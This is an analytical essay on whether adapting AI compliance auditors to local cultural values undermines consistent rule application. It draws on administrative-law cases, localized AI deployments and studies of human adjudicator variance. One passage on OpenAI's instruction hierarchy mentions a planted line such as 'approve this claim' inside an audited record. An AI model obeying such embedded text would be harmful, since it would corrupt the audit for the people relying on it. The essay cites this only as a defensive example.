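# Consistency of rule application by AI auditors adapted to local values

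## What does it mean to adapt an AI auditor to local values?

An AI auditor is a language model that checks a document against a written rule and gives it a compliance label, such as "compliant" or "violation". The document might be an expense claim, an import application or an inspection report. Companies and public bodies have long employed people to do this work, and they generally want identical claims to get the same answer. Developers and governments have begun to adapt language models to particular countries. Cultural adaptation is any change to a model's instructions or training meant to make it reflect the values of a place or group. As a side effect, it might make a model apply the same rule differently to the same document. That would matter because the law often requires officials and employers to treat like cases alike, though it sometimes allows for local differences.

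### From a document to a label

Suppose a supplier gives an employee a festival gift worth 80 dollars, and the employee does not report it. The company has a short record of these facts and wants to know whether the employee broke its rule on gifts. The rule could take several forms:

- Version A requires employees to report gifts above 50 dollars.
- Version B forbids "lavish" gifts.
- Version C exempts "customary local hospitality" from the duty to report.

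To get a label from a model, a developer puts together a single text. It usually opens with instructions that state the task, the permitted labels and whether the model should give reasons, followed by the rule and then the record of the gift. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The label therefore depends partly on the model's written reasons if they come before it, but not if they come after.

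Let *I* be the instructions, *R* the rule, *D* the document and θ the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The model gives each possible label *y* a probability P(*y* | *I*, *R*, *D*; θ). It processes all the texts in the same calculation, and no separate part of it stores the rule and applies it mechanically. An irrelevant phrase in the instructions, such as the name of a country, can therefore in principle change the probabilities. Software usually samples the label from these probabilities, so the label can also change between two runs on identical input, even before anyone has adapted the auditor.

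Developers do try to give some parts of the input more weight than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns each instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are "root" rules, system messages from OpenAI, developer instructions, user instructions, and "guidelines" that context alone can override. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. In a gift auditor that runs on one of these models, the rule would normally be in the developer's message and the record would arrive as quoted text, so the model should not follow a line in the record such as "approve this claim".

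The ranking is less helpful for local values. If a developer puts the rule and a description of local custom in the same message, both have the same authority, so the ranking does not determine which takes precedence. The levels also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Which labels could properly differ by place?

Version A is a closed rule, one whose terms leave little to judgment. Eighty is more than fifty and the employee made no report, so the label is "violation" in both Tallinn and Abu Dhabi. Someone could still argue that a shared meal is not a "gift", or that the price the supplier paid should count instead of the shop price, but those arguments are equally strong everywhere, including in cultures that value generosity.

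Version B relies on an open standard, a rule with a term that needs judgment. A pen is not lavish and a car is, but an 80-dollar hamper could be judged either way. One might compare its value with local wages, since 80 dollars is a few hours' pay in some cities and more than a week's in others. Or one might ask how people in the place regard gifts of this kind. The wage comparison uses a fact about the place, while asking about attitudes brings in its values. One cannot tell from the word "lavish" which of these the company had in mind, or whether it wanted the word to mean the same thing in all thirty countries where it has offices.

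Version C also needs judgment, but here the rule itself refers to local custom. A well-informed person could find out whether suppliers in a given city customarily give festival gifts of this size. The same gift can therefore be correctly judged "compliant" in one city and a "violation" in another. A model that knows nothing about either city will do badly on version C, so some local knowledge makes a model a better auditor.

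*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, separates questions where both options are legitimate from questions where an answer can be objectively incorrect. Compliance questions include both kinds. Version A has a wrong answer, but version B may have no answer that everyone would accept when the gift is worth 80 dollars. In that case, labels that change from place to place are inconsistent even though none of them is clearly a mistake.

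Now suppose the company finds that its auditor calls the gift a violation in one country and compliant in another. That alone does not tell it much, because any of these could be the cause:

- A different law applies. One country's own rules might set the reporting limit at 100 dollars, and the model has correctly worked from another text.
- The same law refers to local facts, as version C does, and the facts differ.
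- The model has read the same law, on the same facts, through local values. Under version A, for instance, it might excuse the missing report because its instructions tell it to respect a culture in which recording a gift seems rude.

The concern here is only with reading the same law through local values. In the notation above, *R*, *D* and the relevant facts stay fixed, someone changes *I* or θ to reflect local values, and *y* changes. Version A shows this most clearly, since local values should not affect the answer. In version B, the boundary between facts and values is blurred, and reasonable people will disagree about some verdicts.

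### Ways of adapting a model

The simplest method is to name a country in the instructions, as in "You assist compliance officers in Kazakhstan." This doesn't specify what should change, so the model relies on whatever it learned to associate with Kazakhstan in training, which could be statutes, prices, etiquette or stereotypes. A developer can instead describe the local values, for example by writing that festival gifts express respect between business partners and that refusing one gives offence. Anyone can then read the description and object to it. But the description can be accurate about the culture and still have nothing to do with version A.

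Changing the language is another form of adaptation. Translating only the instructions or the record leaves the rule's wording alone, but translating the rule changes *R* itself. The nearest word for "lavish" in another language may be stronger or milder, so a new label might come from the translation rather than from any values. Didenko and colleagues gave their test to twenty models and also gave eleven of them a Russian version. Some scores moved by more than 20% of the scale across changes of role, topic, language and temperature (a setting that controls randomness), although the ranking of the models stayed stable. So the values a model expresses can shift even when nobody set out to adapt it. The test has no rules to apply and no right answers, so it cannot show whether compliance labels would shift too.

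A system can also retrieve local guidance by searching a store of documents and pasting the relevant passages into the input. Some of these documents, such as a ministry's binding note on the meaning of "lavish", are close to being a different law, while others, such as a handbook of business etiquette, are statements of values. Under the Model Spec, text that arrives through a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some, so the developer of an auditor built on OpenAI's models has to decide which documents the model should obey and which it should treat only as information.

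Further training changes the model's parameters, θ. Developers show the model many examples of the answers they want, or reward it for producing them, until its behaviour shifts. The change applies to every document, including those where local values are irrelevant, and an inspector cannot detect it by reading the input. Didenko and colleagues cite a related method from Dang, Kieu and Masud, who located cultural values in a model's internal activity and steered that activity in a chosen direction while the model ran.

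Adapting a model to local values may not change its verdicts. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies that found only a weak link between a model's values and its behaviour. Shen and colleagues compared the weight a model gave to a value with its ratings of the corresponding actions and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, several of them negative or not statistically significant. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. These results suggest that a developer could tune a model until its survey answers matched a country's without changing how it labels gift records, or could change the labels without changing the survey answers. The studies don't settle whether either would happen, because rating actions and making donations are different tasks from applying a written rule.

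### Adaptation in practice

Didenko and colleagues describe state-funded "sovereign" models and national strategies that increasingly require developers to align a model's behaviour with local norms. But most countries cannot build a leading model themselves, and OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) offers them an adapted version of a global one. The company wants its AI to speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect local norms and values. An auditor needs to treat these separately, even if a chatbot can safely treat them as one, because a change in the applicable law should change some of the labels it assigns and a change in values usually should not.

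OpenAI also sets limits. Some apply to every deployment, such as the bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. Others cover only the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those products, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", and the model must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in such products. The Model Spec makes an exception for legal compliance, which roughly matches the case where a different law applies.

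Such a limit would be valuable in an auditor because a compliance label is all substance. But the consumer commitments do not bind an auditor. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require developers who build on its models, and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to follow these principles. A ministry that built its own auditor would be in that group. The word "facts" would also leave some doubt in a case like version B, where two auditors could agree on every fact about the hamper and still disagree about whether it was lavish.

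The pilot that OpenAI describes most fully is in Estonia. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would bring ChatGPT Edu, its education version, to the country's secondary schools, starting with 10th and 11th graders. A year later it was testing a localized version that incorporated Estonian curricula and teaching methods. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Estonian scientists helped develop the product around the idea that pupils should direct their own learning. OpenAI (2026) reported that the pilot had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026, and that further localization was the next phase. The wider education programme also includes countries such as Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. The Estonian pilot mainly adapts teaching, and the accompanying research with the University of Tartu and Stanford concerns how pupils learn. Neither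 is likely to reveal much about how an adapted model applies rules.

The plan for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) involves political values more directly. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model instead of building a new one. The fine-tuned model would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Details were still open, and the global version of ChatGPT was to remain available in the country.

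These are general assistants, and none of the announcements presents them as auditors. The UAE government's own assistant, Mira, looks similar. *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (Al Nowais, 2026) describes it as a tool for raising service standards, due in March 2027.

Abu Dhabi, however, has a system that checks compliance. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against the emirate's rules, beginning with food imports. The project converts written regulations into a form that AI systems can read and links each assessment to the rule it is based on. Officials make the final decisions. *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (CairoScene, 2026) adds that the system is not meant to make decisions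 on its own in high-stakes areas or in cases that materially affect people's rights. Planned uses include procurement and HR compliance, where one would expect to find rules about gifts.

It is unclear how far the project has progressed. CairoScene reports active use cases in 40 government entities, while Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports a single pilot. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says TAMM, the emirate's public-service platform, handles routine approvals and compliance checks.

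How officials handle a word like "lavish" when turning a regulation into automated checks could matter a good deal for consistency. If they replace it with a sum of money, they turn an open standard into a closed rule, and local values enter once, through a decision that others can inspect. If they leave the word in place, the model has to interpret it in each case, and any cultural adaptation can influence the result.

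The Abu Dhabi system may not use a culturally adapted model at all. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, is working on the food-import pilot, so the same corporate group is involved in both the compliance project and the reported UAE version of ChatGPT. But Stanciuc, CairoScene and the Free Press Journal mention no tuning to Emirati values in the compliance system, and none of them connects the system to the UAE version of ChatGPT.

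## When must the same rule give the same result, and when may local values count?

When a public body uses an AI auditor to check permit applications, as Abu Dhabi has begun to do, an applicant may discover that a competitor with a matching file got a better result. Whether the applicant can do anything about it depends on the country's administrative law. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany have dealt with this complaint. They agree that an authority needs some reason for treating like cases differently, but they disagree about how good the reason has to be and what remedy the losing party can get. None of the decisions discussed here involved a machine, but applying them to AI auditors seems a fairly safe inference, because the complaint concerns the result and the reasons for it, regardless of who or what produced them.

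### What an authority owes the next applicant

The American case concerns an annual fee that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) charges electric utilities, based on how much electricity each transmits between states. A utility reports its figure by April 30 and may correct it until the end of the year. In November 2002 FERC told Kansas City Power and Light that it would be audited, and the auditors concluded that the company had overstated its figure for 2001. The company submitted a correction in March 2003, two months after the deadline, and FERC accepted it. Westar Energy learned of this, found similar errors in its own reports, and in December 2003 asked FERC to waive the deadline for it too, but FERC refused.

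Westar challenged the refusal, and in *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company. It held that an agency that makes an exception in one case must make it in a similar case or "point to a relevant distinction between the two cases". FERC had argued that its regulations set a clear deadline and that waivers would force it to recalculate bills. The court replied that those arguments might justify never accepting a late correction, but they applied equally to both companies. FERC's only reason for treating them differently was its claim that its own auditors had held up the Kansas City filing, and the judges found no evidence for that. FERC's lawyers offered new explanations at the hearing, but the court would not uphold the order on those grounds because it judges an agency by the reasons the agency gave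 when it made its decision. The court sent the case back to FERC, which could still refuse Westar if it identified a real difference.

The deadline was a closed rule, and nobody disagreed about what it meant. The unequal treatment came from an exception, and an AI auditor could produce the same problem by excusing a breach in one file but not in the next. The court also refused to accept late explanations from FERC's lawyers, and an agency would probably face the same refusal if it had its model write a justification only after somebody complained.

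British courts demand less. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, was investigating price-fixing in the tobacco market. It offered companies lower penalties if they admitted the infringement and cooperated. One of the companies that accepted, TM Retail, asked what would happen if another company appealed and won, and the regulator assured it that it would share the benefit. Six companies later appealed successfully, and the regulator repaid TM Retail's penalty with a contribution towards interest. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had signed the same kind of agreement but never asked for an assurance, requested the same repayment, and the regulator refused.

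The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). It held that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment. Consistency is generally desirable, and a court will intervene if an inconsistent decision is irrational or unlawful on another ordinary ground. The court found that the regulator had acted rationally. Its assurance had been a mistake, but TM Retail said it had relied on the assurance and would have had a strong case for a late appeal, whereas the other two had knowingly accepted the risk that someone else would win an appeal. Lord Briggs added that when an authority can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating people less equally, the choice belongs to the authority, not the court.

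The gap between the two countries may be narrower than it sounds, since the Supreme Court thought the regulator would also have won under a stricter test of "objective justification". Carter and Whittle, in *Public and regulatory*, take the judgment to mean that cases must be treated the same unless there is a valid reason for a difference, and that the decision-maker judges whether there is one, subject to the courts' review for rationality. But Lord Sumption, quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *“Unfairness” in Administrative Law*, objected that any such formula leaves open "what counts as a valid reason for treating them differently", which is the central difficulty for a culturally adapted auditor.

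Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees equality before the law, and courts have derived from it a doctrine called the self-binding of the administration. An authority's internal guidelines normally give citizens no rights. But once the authority has established a practice of applying them in a certain way, it must treat the next applicant the same way. According to a model case solution from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026), the practice must be lawful and cover the applicant, and the authority must have no objective reason to depart from it.

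An authority's consistent practice can determine who benefits from a rule, as a recent case over 30 euros shows. In VG Würzburg's *Kein Erstattungsanspruch für Kleiderreinigung bei Dienstreisen zur Ausbildungsqualifizierung* (2026), a Bavarian police officer training for a higher grade had dealt with dead bodies on three trips. Letters from the interior ministry let "police case officers" claim a flat sum when a body was in a revolting state. He argued that he did the same work as the permanent staff and should get the same money. The administrative court in Würzburg declined to decide whether the ordinary meaning of "case officer" included him. It held that only the authority's understanding and application of the term across Bavaria mattered. The authority consistently excluded trainees, and the court accepted that distinction as lawful and rejected his claim.

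A model that read the ministry's letters more faithfully than the officials did would pay the trainees and so break the practice that the law protects. But according to Mohr Siebeck's *Gleichmaessigkeit der Verwaltung durch Verwaltungsvorschriften* (2025), even a settled practice cannot bind anyone when the guidelines merely interpret a legal norm. So before checking an auditor for consistency, a German authority would need to know whether the auditor should match the officials' past decisions or the correct reading of a statute.

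German courts also hold that there is no equality in illegality. If an authority unlawfully grants a benefit to one person, the next person cannot demand it too. Bangel's Heidelberg doctoral thesis, *Gleichheit im Unrecht*, sets out the usual arguments. The constitution binds the administration to statute, and its guarantee of equality before the law does not include a right to equal treatment that breaks the law. If it did, an authority could change a statute in effect by breaking it often enough.

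Bangel accepts that most lawyers hold this view but thinks it too rigid, because the disappointed applicant cannot challenge the other person's benefit either and so gets nothing. He argues that equality and legality have the same constitutional rank, so a court should weigh them in each case. Legality would usually outweigh equality, but a claim to equal treatment might succeed where the authority enforces the law without any system. The authority could then return to lawful practice after a transition period. An auditor whose labels varied for no discernible reason might come close to this exception.

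On the prevailing view, consistency does not justify repeating errors. Suppose an agency's auditor has wrongly excused late applications in one regional office. In Germany, applicants in other regions could not demand the same leniency. In Britain, wanting to stop repeating a mistake could be reason enough for the agency to refuse them. In the United States, Westar suggests that the agency itself would have to give that reason when it refused them, and show that it was true. Suppose instead that the agency defends the leniency by saying that people in that region take deadlines less seriously. The doctrines require a relevant distinction, a rational ground or an objective reason, but they do not settle whether a local attitude can be one. Cases in which courts have admitted local values give more guidance.

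### How local values enter a shared rule

A European directive on cosmetics required member states to prevent product names that imply characteristics the product does not have. Lancaster sold a skin cream called Monteil Firming Action Lifting Extreme Creme. Its competitor Estée Lauder asked a court in Cologne to ban the name, arguing that "lifting" led buyers to expect results as lasting as those of surgery. Wilhelmsson (2006) explains in *Harmonizing Unfair Commercial Practices Law* that a consumer organization had already obtained a similar ban against Estée Lauder, which wanted Lancaster to face the same restriction. Lancaster replied that nobody had objected to the name in other member states.

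A German court would have banned the name of a cream if it misled about 10% to 15% of consumers, and it asked the European Court of Justice whether European law allowed this. In *Estée Lauder Cosmetics v Lancaster Group* (2000), the Court based its answer on an imagined average consumer who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The judges thought that, at first sight, such a person ought not to expect a lasting effect from a cream. But they left the decision to the national court, which had to consider whether "social, cultural or linguistic factors" gave the word a different meaning for German consumers. It could commission an opinion survey if it was unsure. European law did not fix the share of misled consumers that would justify a ban, so the national court had to set that share under its own law.

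The same name could therefore be lawful in France and misleading in Germany under one directive. This is consistent, because whether a name misleads depends on what buyers believe, which may differ between countries. The court had reasoned similarly about "Cottonelle", a trade mark for toilet paper and disposable handkerchiefs that contained no cotton.

However, nobody had shown that Germans understood "lifting" differently. Wilhelmsson quotes the Advocate General, who advises the court, as saying that the German judges had not identified anything that made German consumers easier to mislead. Wilhelmsson also finds few indications of when cultural factors should decide a case. The court applied its test to a mistake that posed no risk to public health, so the case offers less support for local variation in areas such as food safety.

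The American case concerned values more directly. William Hamling and his co-defendants had mailed about 55,000 copies of a sexually explicit advertisement for an illustrated edition of a presidential commission's report on obscenity. The trial judge told a jury in southern California to apply the standards of the country as a whole, and it convicted the defendants under a federal statute against mailing obscene material. While the case was on appeal, the Supreme Court decided in *Miller v. California* that the Constitution did not require a national standard. Jurors were to judge material as "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would.

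In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four and applied the *Miller* test to the federal obscenity statute. Jurors could draw on what they knew of the average person in their own community, as they do when they decide what a "reasonable" person would have done. The majority accepted that a distributor might face different standards in different federal districts. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that local standards went against both Congress and the Constitution. The majority answered that an earlier decision had settled the point and that distributors faced the same variation under state obscenity laws.

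The jurors were not supposed to apply their own values. The Court explained that community standards exist partly to keep a verdict from resting on a juror's personal opinion or on the reaction of an unusually sensitive person. In a 1977 case under the same statute, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state legislature could not declare the community's standards either, any more than it could define "reasonableness". The jury could consider Iowa's own obscenity law as evidence, but that law did not determine what the standards were.

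Hamling is an imperfect model for an auditor. The Court noted that American law had long tolerated different juries reaching different results on the same material, but an agency bound by Westar could not excuse inconsistent results that way. Jurors also live in the community whose standards they report, while a language model has only been trained on text about it.

### A test of relevance

In both cases, the rule itself made a local fact or value relevant. Buyers' beliefs counted because the directive was about misleading names, and a community's standards counted because of how the Supreme Court defined obscenity. This suggests testing any difference between two labels by asking whether the rule makes the local fact or value behind that difference relevant.

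In the notation from the previous section, the right label is *y* = *f*(*R*, *D*, *L*), where *f* is the correct reading of the rule and *L* is everything true of a place, including what people there value. Two places must get the same label for the same document if no change in *L* can alter *y*. If some part of *L* can alter *y*, the labels may differ, but only because of that part.

Someone with the authority to interpret a rule must have decided whether "the rule itself" calls for local values, because the wording alone may not show it. The American statute banned "obscene, lewd, lascivious, indecent, filthy or vile" articles and did not mention communities, and the European directive did not mention culture. In each case, a court with authority over the text supplied the link.

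Version A of the gift rule, with its limit of 50 dollars, is the easy case because nothing in *L* can change the label. If the company forgives employees who find it rude to record gifts, it is making an exception, and under the reasoning in Westar it would have to forgive others in a similar position or explain the difference.

Version C exempts "customary local hospitality", so the auditor may consider only local customs of hospitality, not, for example, local views on paperwork. Someone must also decide whose customs count, since those of a city, a trade and a religious community can all differ. To prove a custom, the company could follow the European court and commission a survey. A branch manager's announcement that hampers are customary would, like the Iowa statute, be useful but not conclusive evidence.

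Version B bans "lavish" gifts, and whether local values count depends on why the company wrote the rule. If it wants to avoid gifts that outsiders would take for bribes, the expectations of local observers matter, as German buyers' expectations did. If it is more worried that employees will feel indebted to suppliers, local wages may be a better guide than local manners. If it wants a single ethical standard everywhere, neither should count. Until the company chooses among these purposes, the test gives no answer, and an auditor that infers one from the name of a country is in effect making company policy.

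The courts set some limits on the use of local values, which matter because almost any open standard can be read as relative to a community. The European judges required the national court to determine whether German consumers really understood the word differently, rather than presume that they did. In Hamling, the court treated local values as something jurors find out about their neighbours. Either condition would exclude an auditor that becomes more lenient merely because its instructions mention Kazakhstan, without any finding about what people there think of the gift.

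### Whom the duties bind

These duties mostly bind public authorities. Westar won under a statute on the review of federal agencies. The law firm Kingsley Napley quotes Lord Sumption describing equality as usually an application of "the ordinary requirement of rationality imposed on public authorities". The German doctrine applies to the administration, including the state as an employer. In *Übernahme vom Tarifangestellten- in das Beamtenverhältnis auf Probe nur bei besonderem Fachwissen* (2020), the Federal Administrative Court considered a public employer that had listed the qualifications for moving staff into civil-service posts. Once the employer had adopted the list to ensure even treatment, it owed applicants a decision free of arbitrariness and abuse.

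A private company that audits its own staff's gifts is outside all three doctrines. Anti-discrimination law binds private employers in many countries, but it generally forbids unequal treatment on particular grounds, such as religion or ethnic origin, and does not impose a general duty to treat like cases alike. It could still matter a great deal if an auditor reacts to an employee's name. Staff might also be able to rely on a company's promise of consistency in a contract or code of conduct. Gallaher is a reason not to expect too much from such promises, because the regulator there had committed itself to "equal treatment principles" and the claimants still got no money. A ministry that buys its auditor from a private vendor normally remains responsible for the decision and still has the duty to treat like cases alike.

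Comparing authorities is harder still. In *Horvath v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2009), Mr Horvath complained to the European Court of Justice that parts of the United Kingdom had set different standards for farmland under the same European regulation. The disputed requirements concerned the upkeep of visible public rights of way, according to the court's *Opinion of Advocate General*. The court held that where devolved administrations have the power to set the standards, differences between them "cannot, alone, constitute discrimination". Hunt (2018), in *Devolution and differentiation*, notes that scholars had mostly recognized room for such differences between member states, and uses the case to explore variation within one. The Würzburg court likewise looked at practice across Bavaria, the authority's territory.

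If ministries in two countries run the same model and it applies "reasonable" more strictly in one of them, an applicant probably has no legal complaint about the difference, because each ministry answers for its own practice. The duty to apply rules consistently has force when a single authority adapts its auditor for different groups of people, such as by giving it one set of cultural instructions for applications in Arabic and another for applications in English. Administrative law constrains multinational companies the least, even though they are the organizations most likely to apply one text in thirty countries.

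### Is a uniform reading neutral?

The relevance test treats the uniform reading as the default and requires a justification for applying local values. Many critics of global platforms think this is backwards, because the default already reflects somebody's values. Facebook, the most familiar example, applies one set of Community Standards to users around the world. In the subtitle of *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, Shahid and Vashistha (2023) ask whether such a standard resembles "Utopian Equality or Western Power Hegemony".

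Shahid and Vashistha interviewed 19 Bangladeshi users whom Facebook had restricted, and concluded that the moderation system put Western norms at the centre. In their examples, Facebook removed a picture of village children swimming in a pond as child nudity. It deleted a group that shared urgent requests for blood donors because it treated the blood groups and phone numbers in the posts as a breach of privacy. It also removed, as racist hate speech, a grandmother's affectionate use of "black diamond" for her dark-skinned grandson. Few people anywhere would object to rules against child nudity or racism. The problem was what the moderators or the software assumed the picture and the nickname meant.

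The interviews illustrate the complaint but cannot measure how common it is, since all 19 people had been penalized. Facebook had rarely told them why. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) comes closer to measuring the problem. Ten Arab annotators judged each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, both by Facebook's written standards and by their own opinion. The annotators' understanding of the standards clearly differed from Facebook's enforcement, even though both were working from the same text. But a sample of deleted posts will contain many ordinary enforcement errors, so the gap may not be entirely cultural.

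The complaint applies fairly well to AI auditors too. A model whose instructions don't name a country still has to interpret "lavish", presumably based on the wages and manners common in its training text. If it then gives the same label everywhere, it will pass any consistency check while applying one society's idea of luxury to all the others.

But some of the Bangladeshi complaints are that the rules were applied too unevenly. A user named Faruk lost access for a week after quoting a taxi driver's Bengali insult, and participants said that Facebook left equivalent English swearing alone. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, which had about 10% of its users. Better Bengali moderation under the same rules would have dealt with Faruk's case, but it might not have saved the picture of the pond.

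Powerful groups may decide what counts as a local value. Shahid and Vashistha themselves warn that platforms often recruit local moderators from existing power hierarchies and government agencies, who may then help suppress dissidents. Global Voices' *Moderate globally, impact locally* (2020) observes that governments are much more likely than journalists or human rights activists to be heard when platforms set policy. According to the study in MediaWell's *Content Moderation in the Global South*, one advantage of a uniform policy is that it "helps prevent external interventions". The 19 users also disagreed about what Bangladeshi values required. Some thought Facebook had removed criticism of religious disrespect out of Islamophobia, while secular users accused it of protecting Islamist posts and deleting criticism of Islam. Anyone writing an instruction to "respect local values" would have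 to choose between these views.

Another response is to use a standard written by a broader group of people. *Neutral Governance* examines David Kaye's 2018 proposal, made when he was a UN Special Rapporteur, that large platforms adopt international human rights law as their own rules. That would answer the objection that a few people in California wrote the rules. It would help less with interpretation, because human rights law also contains many open standards that a person or a model would still have to apply.

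It helps to separate writing a rule from applying it. A flat limit of 50 dollars isn't neutral, because it is tight in a rich city and generous in a poor one. The remedy is to change the limit openly for everyone in that city, so that employees can see the new figure and argue with it. They can't do that if an auditor quietly adjusts the limit case by case. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) seem to want something similar. They overwhelmingly agreed that good moderation is principled and consistent, and one of them traced many of the problems to the fact that "we can't have country- or culture-specific policies". That is a request for written rules that differ by country or culture, which moderators could then apply evenly.

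This works well for limits and deadlines. It works less well for a word like "lavish", since no company can list in advance every gift it means, and whoever reads the word will rely on some sense of what is normal. Wilhelmsson suggests that business people share more of an international culture than consumers do, so rules about dealings between firms may need less local adjustment, though he offers this as an assumption and expects exceptions. A supplier's gift hamper is a dealing between firms, but the norms of the employee's family and neighbours may still affect whether it seems lavish. A company can use one worldwide meaning of "lavish" as long as it tells its staff whose standard applies.

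## How much do human adjudicators differ, and does culture explain it?

Human officials often decide similar cases differently, even where the law requires them to treat like cases alike. Two officials in the same building, applying the same statute, can reach opposite results on very similar cases. A difference between an AI auditor's labels in two countries is easier to judge if we know how much two human auditors in the same country would differ. Studies of judges, asylum officers and accountants give a rough idea, and some also compare people from different countries.

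### Fifty judges and the same files

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment in which federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont chose sentences from written files over six weeks in the spring of 1974. Fifty judges each received up to thirty presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes an offence and the offender's record and background. The first twenty reports came from real cases of ordinary kinds, with names, places and dates changed. Judges did not receive reports on defendants they had sentenced in real life.

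In the first case, which involved extortion or racketeering, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a 65,000-dollar fine. Sentences for a bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years. In each case at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six others chose 5 years or less, so one or two outliers don't explain these ranges.

The study's closest equivalent to a compliance label is the choice between prison and no prison. The judges were unanimous in only 4 of the 20 cases, and they chose prison in all four. Even with the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each case excluded, the remaining judges disagreed about prison in 12 of the 20 cases.

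In the 1974 study, every judge read the same file, so differences between their sentences could not come from differences between defendants. Earlier researchers had compared the sentences that different judges gave to different people, and had to use statistics to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the case. But the judges in the 1974 study knew nobody would go to prison. A few imposed sentences that the law did not allow, which suggests that they took less care than usual.

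Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only a little, because the spread was about as wide for familiar offences and long-serving judges. They also noted that every judge had a report from the same fictitious probation officer, whereas real officers differ. They concluded that the experiment approximated what happened in the courtrooms reasonably well. That seems plausible, though they had no direct way to check it.

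Local tradition explained little of the spread in sentences across the circuit's six districts. Severity did vary by district. In the Eastern District of New York, 57% of the sentences were more severe than the median for the case, compared with 34% in the four smaller districts together. But judges in the same district disagreed widely, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the district mattered a good deal less than the judge. Experienced judges agreed with each other no more than new ones did. Judges in the Eastern District normally consulted two colleagues before passing sentence, but years of this had not given them a common approach.

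The last ten files came in two versions that differed in one detail, and each judge got one of the two at random. In one case, the defendant was addicted to heroin in one version and had no record of addiction in the other. The median sentence was the same for both. However, the statistical test could generally detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

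These numbers do not apply directly to rules about gifts, because federal law at the time left judges wide discretion over sentences, a more open task than deciding whether a hamper is "lavish". The study shows how much trained people can disagree when a rule leaves them discretion, and a closed rule leaves them much less.

### Asylum seekers and the judge they happen to get

Because researchers cannot present the same asylum seeker to many judges, as they could a written file, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) uses government records of about 133,000 decisions by American asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. A person who comes forward to ask for asylum in the United States first sees an asylum officer, who can grant it but more often refers the case to an immigration court, where a judge hears it afresh. Applicants must show a well-founded fear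 of persecution, and a chance of persecution of perhaps ten percent can be enough.

In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Rates ranged from 5% to 96% for Albanians in New York and from 3% to 84% for Indians in San Francisco. One asylum officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none.

Judges' grant rates can differ because some judges get weaker cases than others. But if clerks assign cases at random, every judge in a building gets roughly the same mix, and a large gap between two judges' rates must come from the judges. In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants and another to 81% of 118, a gap of 72 percentage points. The court's average was 36%. With that many cases each, two judges who applied identical standards would differ by more than about 12 points only one time in twenty.

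The asylum offices assign cases at random. The immigration courts come close, using a mostly automated system that balances workloads without regard to the merits of the case. Administrators can move some cases by hand, and in some courts a designated judge hears the cases of unaccompanied children, but these departures from random assignment could not plausibly produce a gap of 72 points.

Comparisons between courts are much weaker evidence, because an applicant's address determines which court hears the case. Chinese applicants had a 7% chance of winning asylum in Atlanta and a 76% chance in Orlando. The applicants in the two cities may have differed, although Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees. They suggested the explanation might be "simply cultural, for lack of a better term". They meant the culture of a court,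 since all of these judges worked for one national agency.

Grant rates can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant asylum in 40% of cases look consistent, but if they would grant it to entirely different people, they disagree about 80% of the applicants. The records contain some signs of this. In one asylum office, only about one officer in eleven had an overall grant rate more than 50% above or below the office average. For Indian applicants alone, 15 of the 39 officers did. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought these officers might disagree about how much persecution there was in India, or how common fraud was among Indian applicants.

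An asylum officer has to decide whether to believe the applicant as well as whether the story meets the legal test, and the asylum records do not separate these decisions. AI auditors that read a fixed expense record have less to differ on.

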